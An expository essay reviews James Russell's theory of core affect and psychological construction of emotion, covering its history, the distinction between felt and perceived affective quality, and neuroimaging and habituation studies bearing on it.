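# Russell's Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotional Episodes

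## Everyday emotion words and Russell's alternative vocabulary

In 2003, the American psychologist James A. Russell, of Boston College, set out an approach to emotion called psychological construction. Russell holds that fear, anger and the other states people call emotions are not basic units of the mind. At every moment a person feels more or less good or bad and more or less energized or tired, and Russell calls the state behind this simple feeling core affect. An episode of fear occurs when a change in core affect coincides with other ordinary processes, such as looking for the cause of the feeling, judging what the situation means and deciding what to do. The mixture differs from one occasion to the next, and English speakers use the word "fear" for mixtures that look sufficiently alike. Many psychologists hold a rival view, close to common sense, that fear is one thing inside a person,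 which is set off by danger and then makes the heart race and the legs run.

Russell, in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion* (2003), asks the reader to picture Alice walking calmly through the woods when a bear steps into her path. She is startled, yells, freezes and then flees. Nobody would hesitate to call this fear, but Alice has other fears. The film *Aliens* frightened her, but she knew she was in no danger, stayed in the theater, enjoyed herself and would pay to see it again. She freezes when she is afraid of falling, and she squashes a spider that she fears but knows to be harmless. She speeds to the airport when she fears missing a flight, buys bonds when she fears a drop in share prices, and telephones the doctor when she fears that her child is ill.

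A feature that defines fear must be present in every case of fear and absent from everything else. Running away fits the bear but few of the other cases. Believing that one is in danger does not fit them all either, since Alice has no such belief about the film or the spider. She also enjoyed the film, so fear does not require feeling bad, and angry or grieving people feel bad too. Even agitation is unnecessary, since someone contemplating a distant danger, in an example from Russell (2009), may be afraid without being agitated at all.

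Some of these cases may well not be fear. Being "afraid" of a fall in share prices, for example, may just be expecting to lose money. But excluding such cases requires a rule, and the word "afraid" does not provide one, since English speakers use it in all of them. Russell accepts that Alice is afraid of the bear and that such events matter, but he doubts that a single scientific model will fit all cases of fear and only those.

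### An emotion as a cause, and an emotion as a pattern

In the traditional picture, an event triggers an emotion, and the emotion causes everything that Alice or an onlooker might notice, including her yell, pounding heart and flight. On this view, Alice ran because she was afraid. Russell concedes that this is a generic sketch and that psychologists have developed different versions of it, some placing a brain circuit between the event and the reaction and others a theoretical construct. The picture is attractive because it explains why the parts of Alice's reaction occur together, why they occur so fast (the package was ready beforehand) and why fear seems to differ in kind from anger.

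Russell removes fear as the cause linking the bear to Alice's reactions. She still yells, her heart still pounds and she still runs, but each reaction needs its own explanation. Her heart speeds up partly because her body is preparing for vigorous action. She runs because she has realized that a bear is close and decided to get away. Someone then notices that the whole pattern resembles what people understand by fear, and classifies it as fear. This may be Alice herself, a hiker behind her or a psychologist, and they may disagree. The arrows in Russell's diagram of the traditional view stand for causes, while those in the diagram of his own view stand for resemblance. Russell calls this "construction" because he thinks people put the sequence together afresh to fit the circumstances, rather than following one fixed in advance by evolution or social rules.

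Russell still has to explain why the encounter with the bear looks so much like a package. He argues that people treat it as the model case of fear because it looks like a package. The parts of the reaction occur singly and in many combinations, and occasionally a combination happens to match the popular idea of fear from beginning to end. Russell compares emotions to constellations. The stars of the Big Dipper are real, but the figure has no role in astronomy, and different cultures have seen different figures in the sky. In an interview with the philosopher Andrea Scarantino (2016), Russell quoted a similar remark by Carroll Izard, who had spent decades developing the rival theory of basic emotions and came to think that the term "emotion" might go the way of "constellation".

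The comparison to a constellation is too strong in one respect. The stars form a figure only for someone looking from the right place, but the parts of Alice's reaction affect one another. Russell himself acknowledges this when he says that distress, for example, makes unpleasant thoughts and memories easier to bring to mind. So some of the unity of a fear episode comes from the processes themselves rather than from an observer noticing a resemblance.

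The disagreement can be tested. If a single inner state produces the racing heart, the facial movement and the flight, these should rise and fall together unless something blocks one of them. If each has its own causes, they should be only weakly correlated. Russell told Scarantino that the weakness of these correlations is one of the most surprising findings in research on emotion. He also predicts that neuroscientists will find no circuit or chemical marker unique to fear.

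### Describing a word and stipulating a term

Russell blames much of the trouble in the field on confusion between two kinds of definition. A *descriptive* definition states what a word means to the people who use it, including their mistaken assumptions, and researchers have to discover it by studying usage. A *prescriptive* definition sets how scientists should use a term, and they can revise it when it works badly. Russell's example is a society's names for its local plants. An anthropologist records that classification as it is, while botanists studying the same plants have arrived at a quite different one. Beliefs about witches affected who lived and who died, so a scholar of witch trials, like the anthropologist, must describe those beliefs accurately without accepting them as true.

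Psychologists of emotion have both jobs, and the question "What is an emotion?" could belong to either. William James used that question as the title of an article in 1884. Dixon (2012), in *"Emotion": The History of a Keyword in Crisis*, points out that "emotion" had then existed as a psychological category for only a couple of generations. There is still no agreed answer, as *A Call for Conceptual Clarity* (2025) notes.

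Vagueness of this kind can make a claim impossible to test. One example is the claim that disgust makes people wrinkle their noses. If a study finds that only a minority of disgusted people do so, a defender of the claim can say that the others were not disgusted enough or that they held the expression back. No finding can refute the claim, because nobody has stated in testable terms what disgust is, how to measure its intensity or when people suppress the wrinkle. Russell used this example with Scarantino to criticize basic emotion theory, though he added that the fault is widespread and that he had made unfalsifiable claims himself.

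Russell leaves "fear", "anger" and "emotion" to descriptive study as *folk categories* (categories of everyday thought and language, which may or may not suit science) and defines new terms for scientific use. He calls "emotion" a constitutional monarch in this scheme, because the word still names the general topic but does not set its limits. The new vocabulary therefore also covers drowsiness and serenity, which few people would call emotions.

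Physicists kept the everyday words "force" and "energy" and defined them more precisely. Russell grants that psychologists could do the same with "fear", for instance by ruling that nothing counts as fear unless it includes unpleasant arousal. He does not recommend this, because he thinks the old concept has a subtle influence and that even his critics have carried its assumptions into their reading of his new terms. Coining a term is also risky, because a stipulated definition can be useless even though it cannot be false. Core affect is therefore justified only if it helps to explain things, and Russell admits that much about the concept remains unspecified.

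### The basic terms

Russell looked for terms for something simpler than fear. Fear of a bear is complicated because it includes a thought about the bear attacking. The psychologists Keith Oatley and Philip Johnson-Laird had argued in 1987 that the basic elements of emotion must be able to occur without being about anything, as in a mood. They proposed five such elements. Russell accepted their argument but used only two dimensions of feeling.

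*Valence* is the dimension from unpleasant to pleasant, ranging from agony to ecstasy. *Arousal* ranges from sleep through drowsiness and alertness to frenetic excitement. Russell uses the term for a state of the central nervous system that a person feels as energy, not for heart rate or any other single bodily measure. *Core affect* is the neurophysiological state that combines valence and arousal, which a person can consciously feel as one simple feeling. When Alice sees the bear, her core affect changes from tranquility to distress.

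*Affective quality* is the capacity of a thing or event to change core affect. When the bear upsets Alice, "upset" describes her core affect and "upsetting" describes the bear's affective quality. People constantly estimate this capacity in the things around them. Russell calls the estimate *perceived affective quality* and treats it as a process separate from the feeling, since it can occur without changing how the person feels.

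An *object*, which Russell writes with a capital O, is whatever a mental state is about, as the person represents it. It need not exist, so a monster in a film or a fall in share prices that never comes can be an object. *Attributed affect* occurs when a person's core affect changes and they take some object to be the cause. Alice's distress and the bear are so vivid and close together in time that she links them at once without noticing. When the cause is less obvious, people have to search for it and can get it wrong.

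*Affect regulation* is action aimed directly at changing core affect, such as drinking coffee to wake up. Alice would be regulating her affect if she drank a brandy to calm down on the evening after she met the bear. Running from the bear does not qualify, even if it brings relief, because she runs to escape the bear.

Russell's five technical terms are core affect, affective quality, attributed affect, affect regulation and object. He also uses *appraisal*, a term from earlier theories, for assessing what an object means for one's goals, prospects and resources. For example, Alice might consider whether the bear is about to charge and whether she could outrun it.

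Russell needs some further terms to connect this vocabulary to ordinary talk of fear. The *script* for fear is people's mental model of how fear typically goes, including its usual ingredients, causes and order of events. An *emotional episode* is an event that resembles the script for some emotion closely enough to count as an instance of that emotion. An episode that fits the script very well, as with the bear, is a *prototypical emotional episode*. If Alice notices that she is afraid, her perception of herself as being in a specific emotion is an *emotional meta-experience*.

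### Where the framework came from

Most of Russell's concepts are old. In *Outlines of Psychology* (1897), the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt arranged simple feelings along three directions: pleasurable to unpleasurable, arousing to subduing, and strain to relaxation. He held that emotions come from combinations of such feelings and suspected that people are never entirely free from feeling. Russell keeps something like the first two directions, but his scheme is simpler. Wundt took "unpleasurable" to be a collective name for a great many different qualities and thought it absurd to equate the unpleasantness of a toothache with that of an intellectual failure. In Russell's scheme, the two can have the same valence and differ in other ways, such as what the person takes the feeling to be about.

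The bear example comes from James's *What is an Emotion?* (1884), which reversed the common-sense order in which we meet a bear, are frightened and run. James argued that the sight of the bear produces bodily changes directly, and that our feeling of those changes is the emotion. Russell takes from this the idea that someone who feels afraid is perceiving their own state, but he does not equate fear with bodily feelings or any other single component. James also said at the outset that he would leave aside feelings of pleasure, displeasure, interest and excitement that have no obvious bodily expression, and Russell's account begins close to those feelings.

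In 1962 Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer proposed that an emotion requires both bodily arousal and an interpretation of that arousal, and they tested the idea by injecting volunteers with adrenaline. According to the online notes to psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, later experimenters could not replicate the results. Russell says he hopes to achieve the synthesis Schachter and Singer sought by combining James's idea of self-perception with modern evidence about the processes involved. He takes this aim from them, but the failed replications do not settle whether his version works.

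Russell came to the study of emotion by studying places. As a student at UCLA he worked with Albert Mehrabian on how surroundings affect people, and he spent the Christmas vacation of 1970 in Mexico photographing places that were distressing, relaxing, exciting or depressing. Their book, *An Approach to Environmental Psychology* (1974), links surroundings to behavior through three emotional responses: pleasure, arousal and dominance. Russell later dropped dominance. He explained to Scarantino that a person can feel good or energized for no known reason, but feeling dominant makes sense only in relation to something outside oneself, so dominance belongs with appraisal.

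The two remaining dimensions underlie the model in Russell (1980), *A Circumplex Model of Affect*. At the time, most psychologists treated states such as distress and excitement as independent of one another. Russell placed them on a circle, or *circumplex*, on which the angle between two states reflects their correlation: pleasure at 0 degrees, excitement at 45, arousal at 90, distress at 135 and displeasure at 180. The circle was weak as a theory of emotion because it put fear and anger, which are both unpleasant and highly aroused, in almost the same place. In 1999, Russell and Barrett addressed this by separating core affect, which the circle represents, from prototypical emotional episodes, which contain much more. The 2003 article then used attribution, appraisal and other processes to account for the rest of these episodes.

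Some critics nevertheless read the framework as a proposal to replace categories such as fear with positions on two dimensions. Russell replied in 2009 that this was a mistake, and that he had never claimed core affect alone could explain facial expressions, bodily changes and behavior. He described psychological construction as an umbrella term for the many processes that produce the components of an episode, link those components, and allow people to classify the result. In *Affect as a Psychological Primitive*, Barrett and Bliss-Moreau (2009) similarly defend the whole tradition since Wundt, noting that most of its members thought affect was necessary but not sufficient for emotion. Barrett has since developed a different constructionist theory, the theory of constructed emotion. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding of emotion*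 (2024) gives the example of a bear, where the brain may anticipate the animal and the bad feelings an attack would bring, and categorize the experience as fear.

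## Core affect: feeling good or bad, energized or tired

Russell defines core affect as "a neurophysiological state that is consciously accessible as a simple, nonreflective feeling". He describes the feeling as an "integral blend" of pleasure or displeasure with some degree of arousal.

Russell uses "neurophysiological state" to mean a condition of the central nervous system at a given moment, so a cheerful temperament influences core affect but is not itself core affect. He treats the neural state and the feeling as two aspects of the same thing rather than as cause and effect, and he leaves aside how neural states can be conscious.

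"Consciously accessible" means that people can notice the state, though they don't always. Core affect is prominent in the mind when it is strong or changing fast, and stays in the background when it is mild or steady. "Simple" and "nonreflective" mean that the feeling requires no thought about oneself. Pride, for example, combines a pleasant feeling, which is core affect, with a thought about oneself, which is not.

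The word "blend" means that a person has one feeling with two aspects. Barrett and Bliss-Moreau explain that people can pay attention to its pleasantness or its arousal, but cannot feel pleasant without also being aroused to some degree. Similarly, a musical note has both pitch and loudness, and nobody hears one without the other. Arousal also differs from the strength of the pleasure, because someone can feel very good and very calm.

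Russell compares core affect with feeling hot or cold. People can notice how warm they are whenever they like, and extremes are hard to ignore. They can feel hot before they learn the word "hot", have any theory of heat, or work out whether the sun or a fever is the cause. Core affect is *primitive* in the same sense. Russell also calls it "irreducible on the mental plane". Someone who tries to analyze the feeling of cold finds no simpler thoughts or feelings inside it and has to turn to biology, which may be very complicated.

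A thermometer measures body temperature regardless of what the person feels, but researchers have no such instrument for core affect. Russell accepts that they must start with what people report and check other indicators against those reports.

### Causes

Genetic differences affect a person's baseline core affect, how much it fluctuates and how strongly it responds to different kinds of events. Hormones, hunger, the time of day and illness shift this baseline. When a virus activates immune cells, neurons respond in ways that alter core affect, which may be why sick people feel bad and listless. Drugs from alcohol to Prozac also change core affect. Weather, smells, noise and company all have small effects at the same time.

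Encountering a bear can overwhelm all these influences, but people who feel bad on a Friday more often do so because of a week of minor stresses. The effect of an event also depends on a person's goals and standards. Russell cites the psychologist E. Tory Higgins, who found that people feel sad when they fall short of an ideal and agitated when they fall short of a duty. Both feelings are unpleasant, but agitation involves higher arousal.

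According to Russell's *virtual reality hypothesis*, core affect responds to whatever occupies consciousness, whether or not it is real, including memories, daydreams, novels and films. People dislike rubber vomit and plastic cockroaches even when they know they are fake. Russell thinks this is useful because people can only imagine the future. Someone unsure about going to a party can picture it, notice whether they feel good or tense, and then decide.

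People have no direct access to these causal connections. They feel only the combined effect of the influences. They cannot detect some influences, such as infrasound, and others pass too quickly to be noticed. Arne Öhman and Joaquim Soares showed snake pictures to people with a snake phobia, masking the pictures so that nobody consciously recognized a snake, and the participants still reported unpleasant arousal. People therefore have to infer why they feel as they do.

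### Effects on thought and action

Russell regards core affect as a running assessment of one's current condition, and he studies its effects on other processes to find its function. The main pattern is *mood congruency*. Feeling good makes pleasant things easier to notice and remember, and feeling bad does the same for unpleasant things. People who feel good also judge things more favorably and are more optimistic about the future. But the effect on judgment depends on what people think is causing the feeling. Someone who attributes a good mood to the sunshine is less likely to let it affect an unrelated judgment.

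Core affect also influences how people think. Displeasure generally makes them more careful and critical, while pleasure makes them rely more on rules of thumb. Anger is an exception. It is usually unpleasant, but Galen Bodenhausen and colleagues found in 1994 that angry people relied more on stereotypes. Russell replies that the angry participants may have been more aroused than the sad or neutral ones, or that the thoughts accompanying anger may have affected their judgment. Either explanation may be right, but he offered both after the result was known. Testing them would require an experiment that separates valence, arousal and these thoughts.

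People perform best at intermediate levels of arousal, and the best level is higher for simple tasks than for complex ones. High arousal also narrows attention.

Core affect influences even reflexes. For example, people startle more strongly when they feel bad. People who feel enthusiastic may choose a harder task and work harder at it, and people who feel depressed may do the opposite. People also compare unlike options, such as a concert and an early night, by how pleasant each would be. Russell presumes that people take their arousal into account when planning but admits there is little evidence for this. People also act to change how they feel, so a sad person may seek cheerful company. Core affect does not determine a specific action, however. Whether Alice hides or runs depends on the bear and the surroundings.

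### How core affect differs from its neighbors

Russell defines a *mood* as prolonged core affect with no object or only a vague one. He does not specify how long a mood must last, though a few seconds of pleasure would hardly count. An emotional episode usually contains much more than core affect, which is not enough by itself to distinguish fear from anger.

Evaluation and liking require something to evaluate or like, whereas core affect in itself is not about anything. Approach and avoidance are behaviors that often accompany pleasure and displeasure, but not always. For example, a distressed toddler approaches its caregiver, and a contented diner stops eating.

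Reward is also different from pleasure, although pleasure helps explain why people return to a restaurant they enjoyed. Psychologists call something a "reward" if it makes the behavior that led to it more likely, and many people take the brain chemical dopamine to be its signal. Barrett and Bliss-Moreau point out that dopamine neurons fire more for surprising treats than for predictable ones, and that dopamine also increases when experimenters pinch a rat's tail. A predictable meal can still be pleasant, so a dopamine response is a poor measure of valence.

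Researchers also cannot read arousal from a single bodily measure. Heart rate, skin conductance and blood pressure correlate poorly with one another, and people's reports of how aroused they feel are only weakly related to any one of them, though more strongly to a combination. A small pilot study, *Real-time biopsychosocial antecedents and correlates of functional neurological symptoms in daily life*, followed healthy people and patients with functional neurological symptoms, such as seizures that epilepsy does not explain. Heart rate predicted felt arousal in the healthy group and skin conductance did not, while the reverse was true in the patients. This pattern may not hold up in larger samples.

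### Hard cases

Waking up feeling wretched for no apparent reason is one of the clearest cases of core affect, because the feeling has no object. It still has causes, perhaps a poor night's sleep or the start of a cold. Russell quotes a person who told interviewers about crying for about ten hours and then trying and failing to work out what was wrong.

Viewers of *The Lion King* feel bad when the lion Mufasa dies, although they know he never lived. Russell thinks there is no single answer to whether they are really grieving, because "grieving" can mean a full emotional episode or only the feeling. The change in core affect is real in either case. Viewers also shed tears and get a lump in the throat, but they don't throw water at a television showing a burning building. Russell infers that core affect is not enough to produce such actions, and that most behavior also requires a perception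 that the events are real. The first inference is sound, but the second is less secure, because viewers also know they can't change the story, and people watching a real disaster on the news may sit just as still.

Core affect can also be neutral and steady, as when someone is absorbed in routine work. Russell suggests that it may then disappear from consciousness. This fits the definition, which requires only that the state be accessible, but it weakens his claim that a person always has core affect. If a report of feeling nothing counts as a report of neutral core affect, no report can show that core affect was absent. Researchers would need another measure to distinguish neutral core affect from its absence.

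The displeasure that comes with pain is core affect, but the pain itself is not, because it has a location in the body and a quality such as burning or stabbing. A toothache is therefore a sensation in the jaw together with a bad feeling that the person connects with the jaw. This division assumes that a toothache and bad news involve the same kind of displeasure, which Wundt denied. Ceko (2022) describes the neural evidence on shared representations as mixed. In animals, single neurons can respond to the affective value of stimuli from different senses, and human brain scans show that different kinds of unpleasant stimuli activate some of the same areas. If each kind of displeasure had its own neural basis, "valence" would name a similarity among feelings rather than a single process.

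### The brain basis

In 2005 Jonathan Posner, Russell and Bradley Peterson proposed that two distinct neurophysiological systems underlie affective states, one for valence and one for arousal. According to *Understanding shame, guilt, embarrassment and pride*, fear in this model involves negative valence and heightened arousal, and people experience these changes as fear when they interpret them in light of the situation and past experience.

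Barrett and Bliss-Moreau are more skeptical of a neat division and attribute core affect to a broad network that includes the orbitofrontal cortex (behind the forehead, above the eyes), insula, amygdala, ventral striatum, hypothalamus and brainstem. One part of the network combines information about an object with information about the body, and another adjusts the heart, hormones and behavior. A meta-analysis of 165 brain-imaging studies found activity in these areas during emotion and affect.

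They found no separate centers for pleasure and displeasure. The amygdala, often described as the brain's fear center, also responds to pleasant pictures and to anything new or uncertain. In rats, the same cells in the ventral striatum can code for reward or threat depending on where the rat is. Barrett and Bliss-Moreau conclude that valence and arousal describe how core affect feels, not how the brain produces it. The brain may still separate pleasure from displeasure at a finer scale, since animal studies suggest that different neurons within the amygdala encode positive and negative emotions. Bo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Neural representation of emotional valence in human amygdala and surrounding regions*, note that researchers have rarely tested this in humans.

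Other brain-imaging results look closer to the two-system proposal. In *Neural Evidence That Human Emotions Share Core Affective Properties*, participants' ratings of valence correlated with activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, and their ratings of arousal with activity in the amygdala. Both correlations held across experiences of fear, happiness and sadness, as one would expect if these emotions share an affective component.

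A stricter test is whether a pattern learned in one setting works in another. In *Dynamic brain connectivity predicts emotional arousal during naturalistic movie-watching*, Ke, Song and colleagues (2025) used brain scans of 16 people watching an episode of *Sherlock* and 35 watching *Friday Night Lights*. Other viewers had rated their own feelings from moment to moment. The researchers trained a computer model to predict the average arousal ratings from how activity in different brain regions rose and fell together. A model trained on one show predicted arousal during the other, with modest correlations of 0.27 and 0.20, and the approach also worked with two further films. The researchers found no such general pattern for valence.

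A general pattern may still exist despite that failure. In *Decoding of arousal and valence from fMRI data obtained during emotion inductions*, White, Ding and colleagues (2025) predicted both dimensions from levels of activity across the brain. They scanned 132 people who between them saw 150 film clips and read 150 short scenarios. Predictions were weaker for the written scenarios, especially for arousal. The relevant activity was widespread and included the cerebellum and brainstem, which fits a distributed network better than two small centers. The predictions show that brain activity contains information about a feeling, but not which parts of that activity produce it.

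### Is core affect a single natural unit?

Scarantino (2009), in *Core Affect and Natural Affective Kinds*, applies Barrett's argument about fear to core affect. Barrett had argued that fear is not a *natural kind*, a category that exists in nature and is not just a human convention, because no single mechanism seems to underlie all its instances. Scarantino agrees about the everyday category of fear but argues that core affect is even more of a mixture, since it covers every emotion as well as fatigue, sleep and serenity. He says researchers who study core affect in a terrified person will learn nothing about core affect in a tired one. He recommends looking for narrower categories, such as positive emotion or a particular kind of fear.

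Part of this objection does not apply to Russell's version of the concept. For Russell, core affect is a component of an episode of fear and does not contain the episode. It is also a variable, like temperature, and physicists can state general laws about temperature even though ice and steam both have one. But Scarantino is right that the concept needs such general laws. Mood congruency and the change in the startle reflex are candidates, though exceptions like the one for anger count against them.

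Another question is whether valence and arousal belong together. *Restricted neural parametric modulation of emotional arousal in autism* reports brain scans of 20 autistic adults and 20 others as they watched emotional film clips. The groups differed in the brain activity that accompanied arousal but not in the activity that accompanied valence. The samples are small, but the result suggests that the two dimensions can vary separately. They are hard to separate in experiments because, as Lindquist (2016) notes, most materials that make people feel good or bad also change their arousal.

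Each dimension may combine several things. The review *Naturalistic Stimuli in Affective Neuroimaging* points out that "valence" can refer to features of a situation, sensations from the body or the overall feeling, and that "arousal" can refer to muscle tension or to alertness in the brain. By contrast, *Arousal as a universal embedding for spatiotemporal brain dynamics* (2025) treats arousal as a single system that spans brain, body and behavior, a broader definition than Russell's.

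Russell can reply that he means only the felt dimensions and that people experience them as one feeling. This defends core affect as a unit of experience. But his definition also calls it a neurophysiological state, and the evidence does not yet show that one unified brain state corresponds to that feeling.

### Seven properties of core affect

Russell's account comes down to seven properties. Some are part of his definition, and others are claims that evidence could overturn.

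1. Core affect is a state of the subject, not a property of whatever causes it.
2. It blends valence and arousal into one state at a time. The blend is part of the definition, but Russell offers the limit of one state at a time as a hypothesis.
3. It is about nothing in itself, though a person may connect it with an object.
4. It is always present and changing, even if the changes are sometimes too small to notice. The neutral case makes this claim hard to test.
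5. It pools many causes that are hidden from the subject, who feels only their combined effect.
6. It biases much of cognition and action, from memory to the startle reflex, without dictating a specific action.
7. It is accessible to consciousness as a simple feeling, which a person can have without naming or explaining it.

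## Perceived affective quality: knowing that something is pleasant without feeling pleasure

Affective quality, Russell's term for a thing's capacity to change core affect, is a disposition, like the solubility of sugar. Sugar is soluble even when it is dry, and a bear is upsetting in this sense even if nobody has met it. Russell describes affective quality with the same two dimensions as core affect, so a garden may be relaxing (pleasant and calming) and a car alarm distressing (unpleasant and arousing).

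Russell treats estimating affective quality as part of ordinary perception. Someone who walks into a pub notices that it is rousing and that a friend there is boring. Russell calls this perception "cold" in itself and "hot" when a change in core affect accompanies it.

Perceived affective quality is defined in terms of core affect, since nobody could explain what "upsetting" means without mentioning being upset. People also tend to learn affective qualities through their feelings, as when they discover that an acquaintance is fun by having fun together. But people can estimate an affective quality without having a feeling at the time. Russell suggests that some estimates need no earlier experience either, because humans may be predisposed to find sweet tastes and symmetrical faces pleasant. Language models that classify text as pleasant or unpleasant raise the further question of whether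 something that has never had core affect could make such estimates.

A disposition is a capacity to have an effect under certain conditions, which Russell does not specify. How funny a joke is depends on who hears it and how often they have heard it. An estimate of its affective quality could therefore be about its effect on people in general, its usual effect on a particular listener, or its effect on that listener now.

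### Affective quality and appraisal

Perceiving affective quality is much simpler than appraising what something means for one's goals and prospects. In Russell's example, a patient appraises a medicine as the best one for their health but perceives its affective quality as foul from its smell and taste.

A medicine that relieves pain can also make the patient feel better, which Russell can accept because he allows the same object to have different affective qualities in its different aspects or stages. A pill for high blood pressure shows the difference between benefit and affective quality more clearly. It may be very good for a patient who never notices it working, but apart from its taste it has hardly any capacity to change core affect.

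Perceived affective quality can also conflict with what a person knows. People may find a spider unpleasant although they know it is harmless. So the estimate, though cold, does not come from careful reasoning.

### Russell's arguments for the distinction

Seeing a lovely garden usually makes people feel better, so perceived affective quality and core affect often change together. Russell still gives several reasons for separating them, some much stronger than others.

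An estimate of affective quality is always about something, such as a tune or a smell, whereas core affect in itself is not about anything. This difference follows from the definitions, so it shows that the concepts differ but not that people can have one without the other. A reaction can also be about an object and still be felt, as Alice's distress at the bear is.

Missed pleasures provide a better argument. People who eat a delicious meal and people who have to leave before it arrives both judge it pleasant, but those who leave feel displeasure, and the better the meal, the worse they feel. Judging the meal pleasant therefore cannot be the same as feeling pleasure. This holds even if, as a critic might reply, the people who leave are reacting to a different object, the unpleasant loss of the meal. They mind the loss only because they still judge the meal pleasant.

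Decisions also require a separation between expected and current feeling. While Alice is still upset about the bear, she expects that a hug from her husband will comfort her. People choosing among several options have to estimate how each would feel, and their current feeling cannot be the estimate for all of them. This is a strong argument that forecasts of feeling differ from current feeling. It is a weaker argument that people make these forecasts without feeling anything, because Russell also says that people imagine an option and notice how they feel. Their forecasts might consist of a rapid series of faint feelings.

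Russell adds that people can perceive many affective qualities at once, such as the dullness of a friend, the calm of a garden and the energy of a tune, but have only one core affect. He explains mixed feelings as the perception of opposite qualities in one object. This argument depends on his hypothesis that nobody can feel good and bad at the same time.

Two other examples rest mostly on intuition. A depressed patient admits that a sunset is beautiful but feels no better for seeing it. Russell also asks his readers to run quickly through a list that includes a gorgeous sunset, a car crash, a delicious meal and the torture of their own child. He doubts that their feelings swing with each item in the two seconds this takes. But his own account of core affect allows that readers may have had small changes in feeling without noticing. He is more convincing when he falls back on the claim that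 whatever readers felt was far weaker than the agony they know such events would cause, since this allows for some feeling.

There is some indirect evidence on whether depressed people can still tell what is pleasant. Teismann, Kissler and Berger (2020), in *Investigating the roles of age, sex, depression, and anxiety*, asked 704 adults in Germany to rate 12 nouns, including "laughter", "foil" and "corpse", from very unpleasant to very pleasant. About 17 percent of the participants screened positive for depression. A statistical model that included depression, anxiety, age and sex explained less than 2 percent of the variation in the ratings, which was not significant. One would expect this result if depressed people can still make these judgments. But the researchers did not measure how participants felt as they read the words, and they classified participants as depressed if they reported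 a diagnosis, whatever their current condition. They also cite evidence that depression affects how people perceive emotional words.

### Felt and semantic valence

In 2003 Russell could cite little experimental support for the distinction. His example was a study in which happy and sad colors influenced how people processed information without changing their core affect. Researchers at the University of Haifa have since tested a very similar distinction directly.

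*Dissociating Affective and Semantic Valence* (Itkes, Kimchi and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes *affective valence*, how pleasant or unpleasant a person's emotional response is, from *semantic valence*, stored knowledge that something is good or bad. The researchers expected repetition to weaken the response but not the knowledge. For example, parents who have washed five apples still know that dirty fruit can make a child ill.

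Fifty students looked at 36 pictures, which were pleasant (such as cute animals), unpleasant (such as injuries) or neutral. Half rated their own feelings. Their instructions explained the difference between feeling and knowing and made clear that they could report feeling nothing. The other half rated how positive or negative the content of each picture was. All of them rated each picture once, saw it 14 more times without rating it, and rated it again on the sixteenth viewing, together with a set of new pictures.

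By then, felt pleasure had declined by about 0.7 standard deviations and felt displeasure by about 0.4. Students reported no feeling at all for 22 percent of the pleasant pictures, up from 10 percent. Their ratings of the pictures' content did not decline, and their ratings of unpleasant content became slightly more negative. New pictures produced stronger feelings again, so tiredness alone does not explain the decline in feeling.

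The students' bodies also responded less, which suggests that they did not report weaker feelings just because they thought the experimenters expected this. The muscle that pulls the mouth into a smile became less active during pleasant pictures, and the heart no longer slowed during unpleasant ones. Not every measure changed significantly. The frown muscle, for example, remained about as active during unpleasant pictures.

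On the first viewing, the pictures' average felt ratings and average content ratings correlated at 0.97. The changes in the two ratings between the first and last viewings correlated at only 0.19, partly because content ratings hardly changed, and a measure that hardly changes cannot correlate strongly with anything. More importantly, felt ratings changed even though content ratings hardly did.

A laboratory in China found the same pattern in *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Affective and Semantic Valence Among Women* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021). The researchers showed each picture 14 times to 47 women, again divided into two groups, and used a scale from −8 to 8.

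| What the women rated | Pictures | First rating | Last rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their feelings | Positive | 3.53 | 1.81 |
| Their feelings | Negative | −3.46 | −1.92 |
| The content | Positive | 3.95 | 3.63 |
| The content | Negative | −4.66 | −4.90 |

Wang and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. During the first second after a picture appeared, repetition changed this activity similarly in both groups. After that, repetition weakened activity over the front of the head in the women who rated their feelings and strengthened activity over the back in those who rated content. This later difference is less secure than the ratings, because the researchers analyzed each group separately, and the one direct comparison they reported for this period was not significant.

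In *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive?*, reactions to images also weakened over ten viewings, slightly faster for positive images than for negative ones.

Other experiments separate feeling from knowledge without relying on habituation. Heimer, Kron and Hertz (2023), in *Temporal dynamics of the semantic versus affective representations of valence*, had people learn the value of neutral stimuli from rewards and then reversed the values. When the rewards varied, people's feelings about the stimuli adapted faster than their knowledge of the values. Their choices also adapted slowly, which fits Russell's view that decisions draw on estimates of affective quality as well as current feeling. When the rewards were fixed, feelings and knowledge adapted at the same rate.

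In *The spread of affective and semantic valence representations across states* (Heimer and Hertz, 2024), 585 people moved through a maze of four locations, one of which contained a good or bad outcome. Bad feelings spread less across the locations than the knowledge that something bad was nearby. Feelings depended relatively more on how recently the outcome had occurred, while knowledge depended relatively more on how the locations connected.

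Itkes and colleagues consider semantic valence similar to Russell's affective quality, but semantic valence is general knowledge about a kind of thing, such as that injuries are bad, whereas affective quality belongs to a particular thing. By the sixteenth viewing, a picture of an injury had lost some of its capacity to upset the viewer, so an accurate estimate of its current effect should have fallen too, but the content ratings did not fall. The students were apparently judging something more stable, such as how injuries usually affect people, or simply whether injuries are good or bad. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people can judge valence while feeling less and less, but they do not establish that people do so by estimating a capacity to change core affect.

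### Automatic evaluation

Russell observes that when people perceive affective quality, such as the loveliness of a garden, they are not aware of making a judgment. Research on *automatic evaluation*, which is quick and unintentional, may help explain this. In 1986 Russell Fazio and colleagues briefly showed people the name of something they liked or disliked, followed by an adjective that they had to classify as good or bad. People responded faster when both words were positive or both negative, as with "cockroach" and "disgusting", even though they had to judge only the adjective. John Bargh and colleagues later reported the effect for a wider range of words.

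Russell takes this research to show that people begin to evaluate a stimulus within 25 milliseconds of encountering it. That figure is too low for a picture or a written word, because signals from the eye take longer than that to reach the visual cortex, but the evidence that evaluation is fast and unintended does not depend on that figure. Bargh also found automatic effects for good and bad but not for activity or potency, two other dimensions that Charles Osgood had found in the meanings of words. If this is right, people may automatically evaluate only the valence of a stimulus and not how arousing it is.

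Psychologists have often treated such rapid responses as signs of an emotional reaction. Itkes and colleagues tested this interpretation with the affective Simon task, in which people say "positive" when they see an animal and "negative" when they see a human, or the reverse. Students took about 33 milliseconds longer when the word clashed with the picture's content, as when they had to say "positive" to an abused animal. The delay was no shorter for pictures they had already seen 16 times. In a second experiment, 30 students saw the same pictures repeatedly during the task itself, and the delay persisted.

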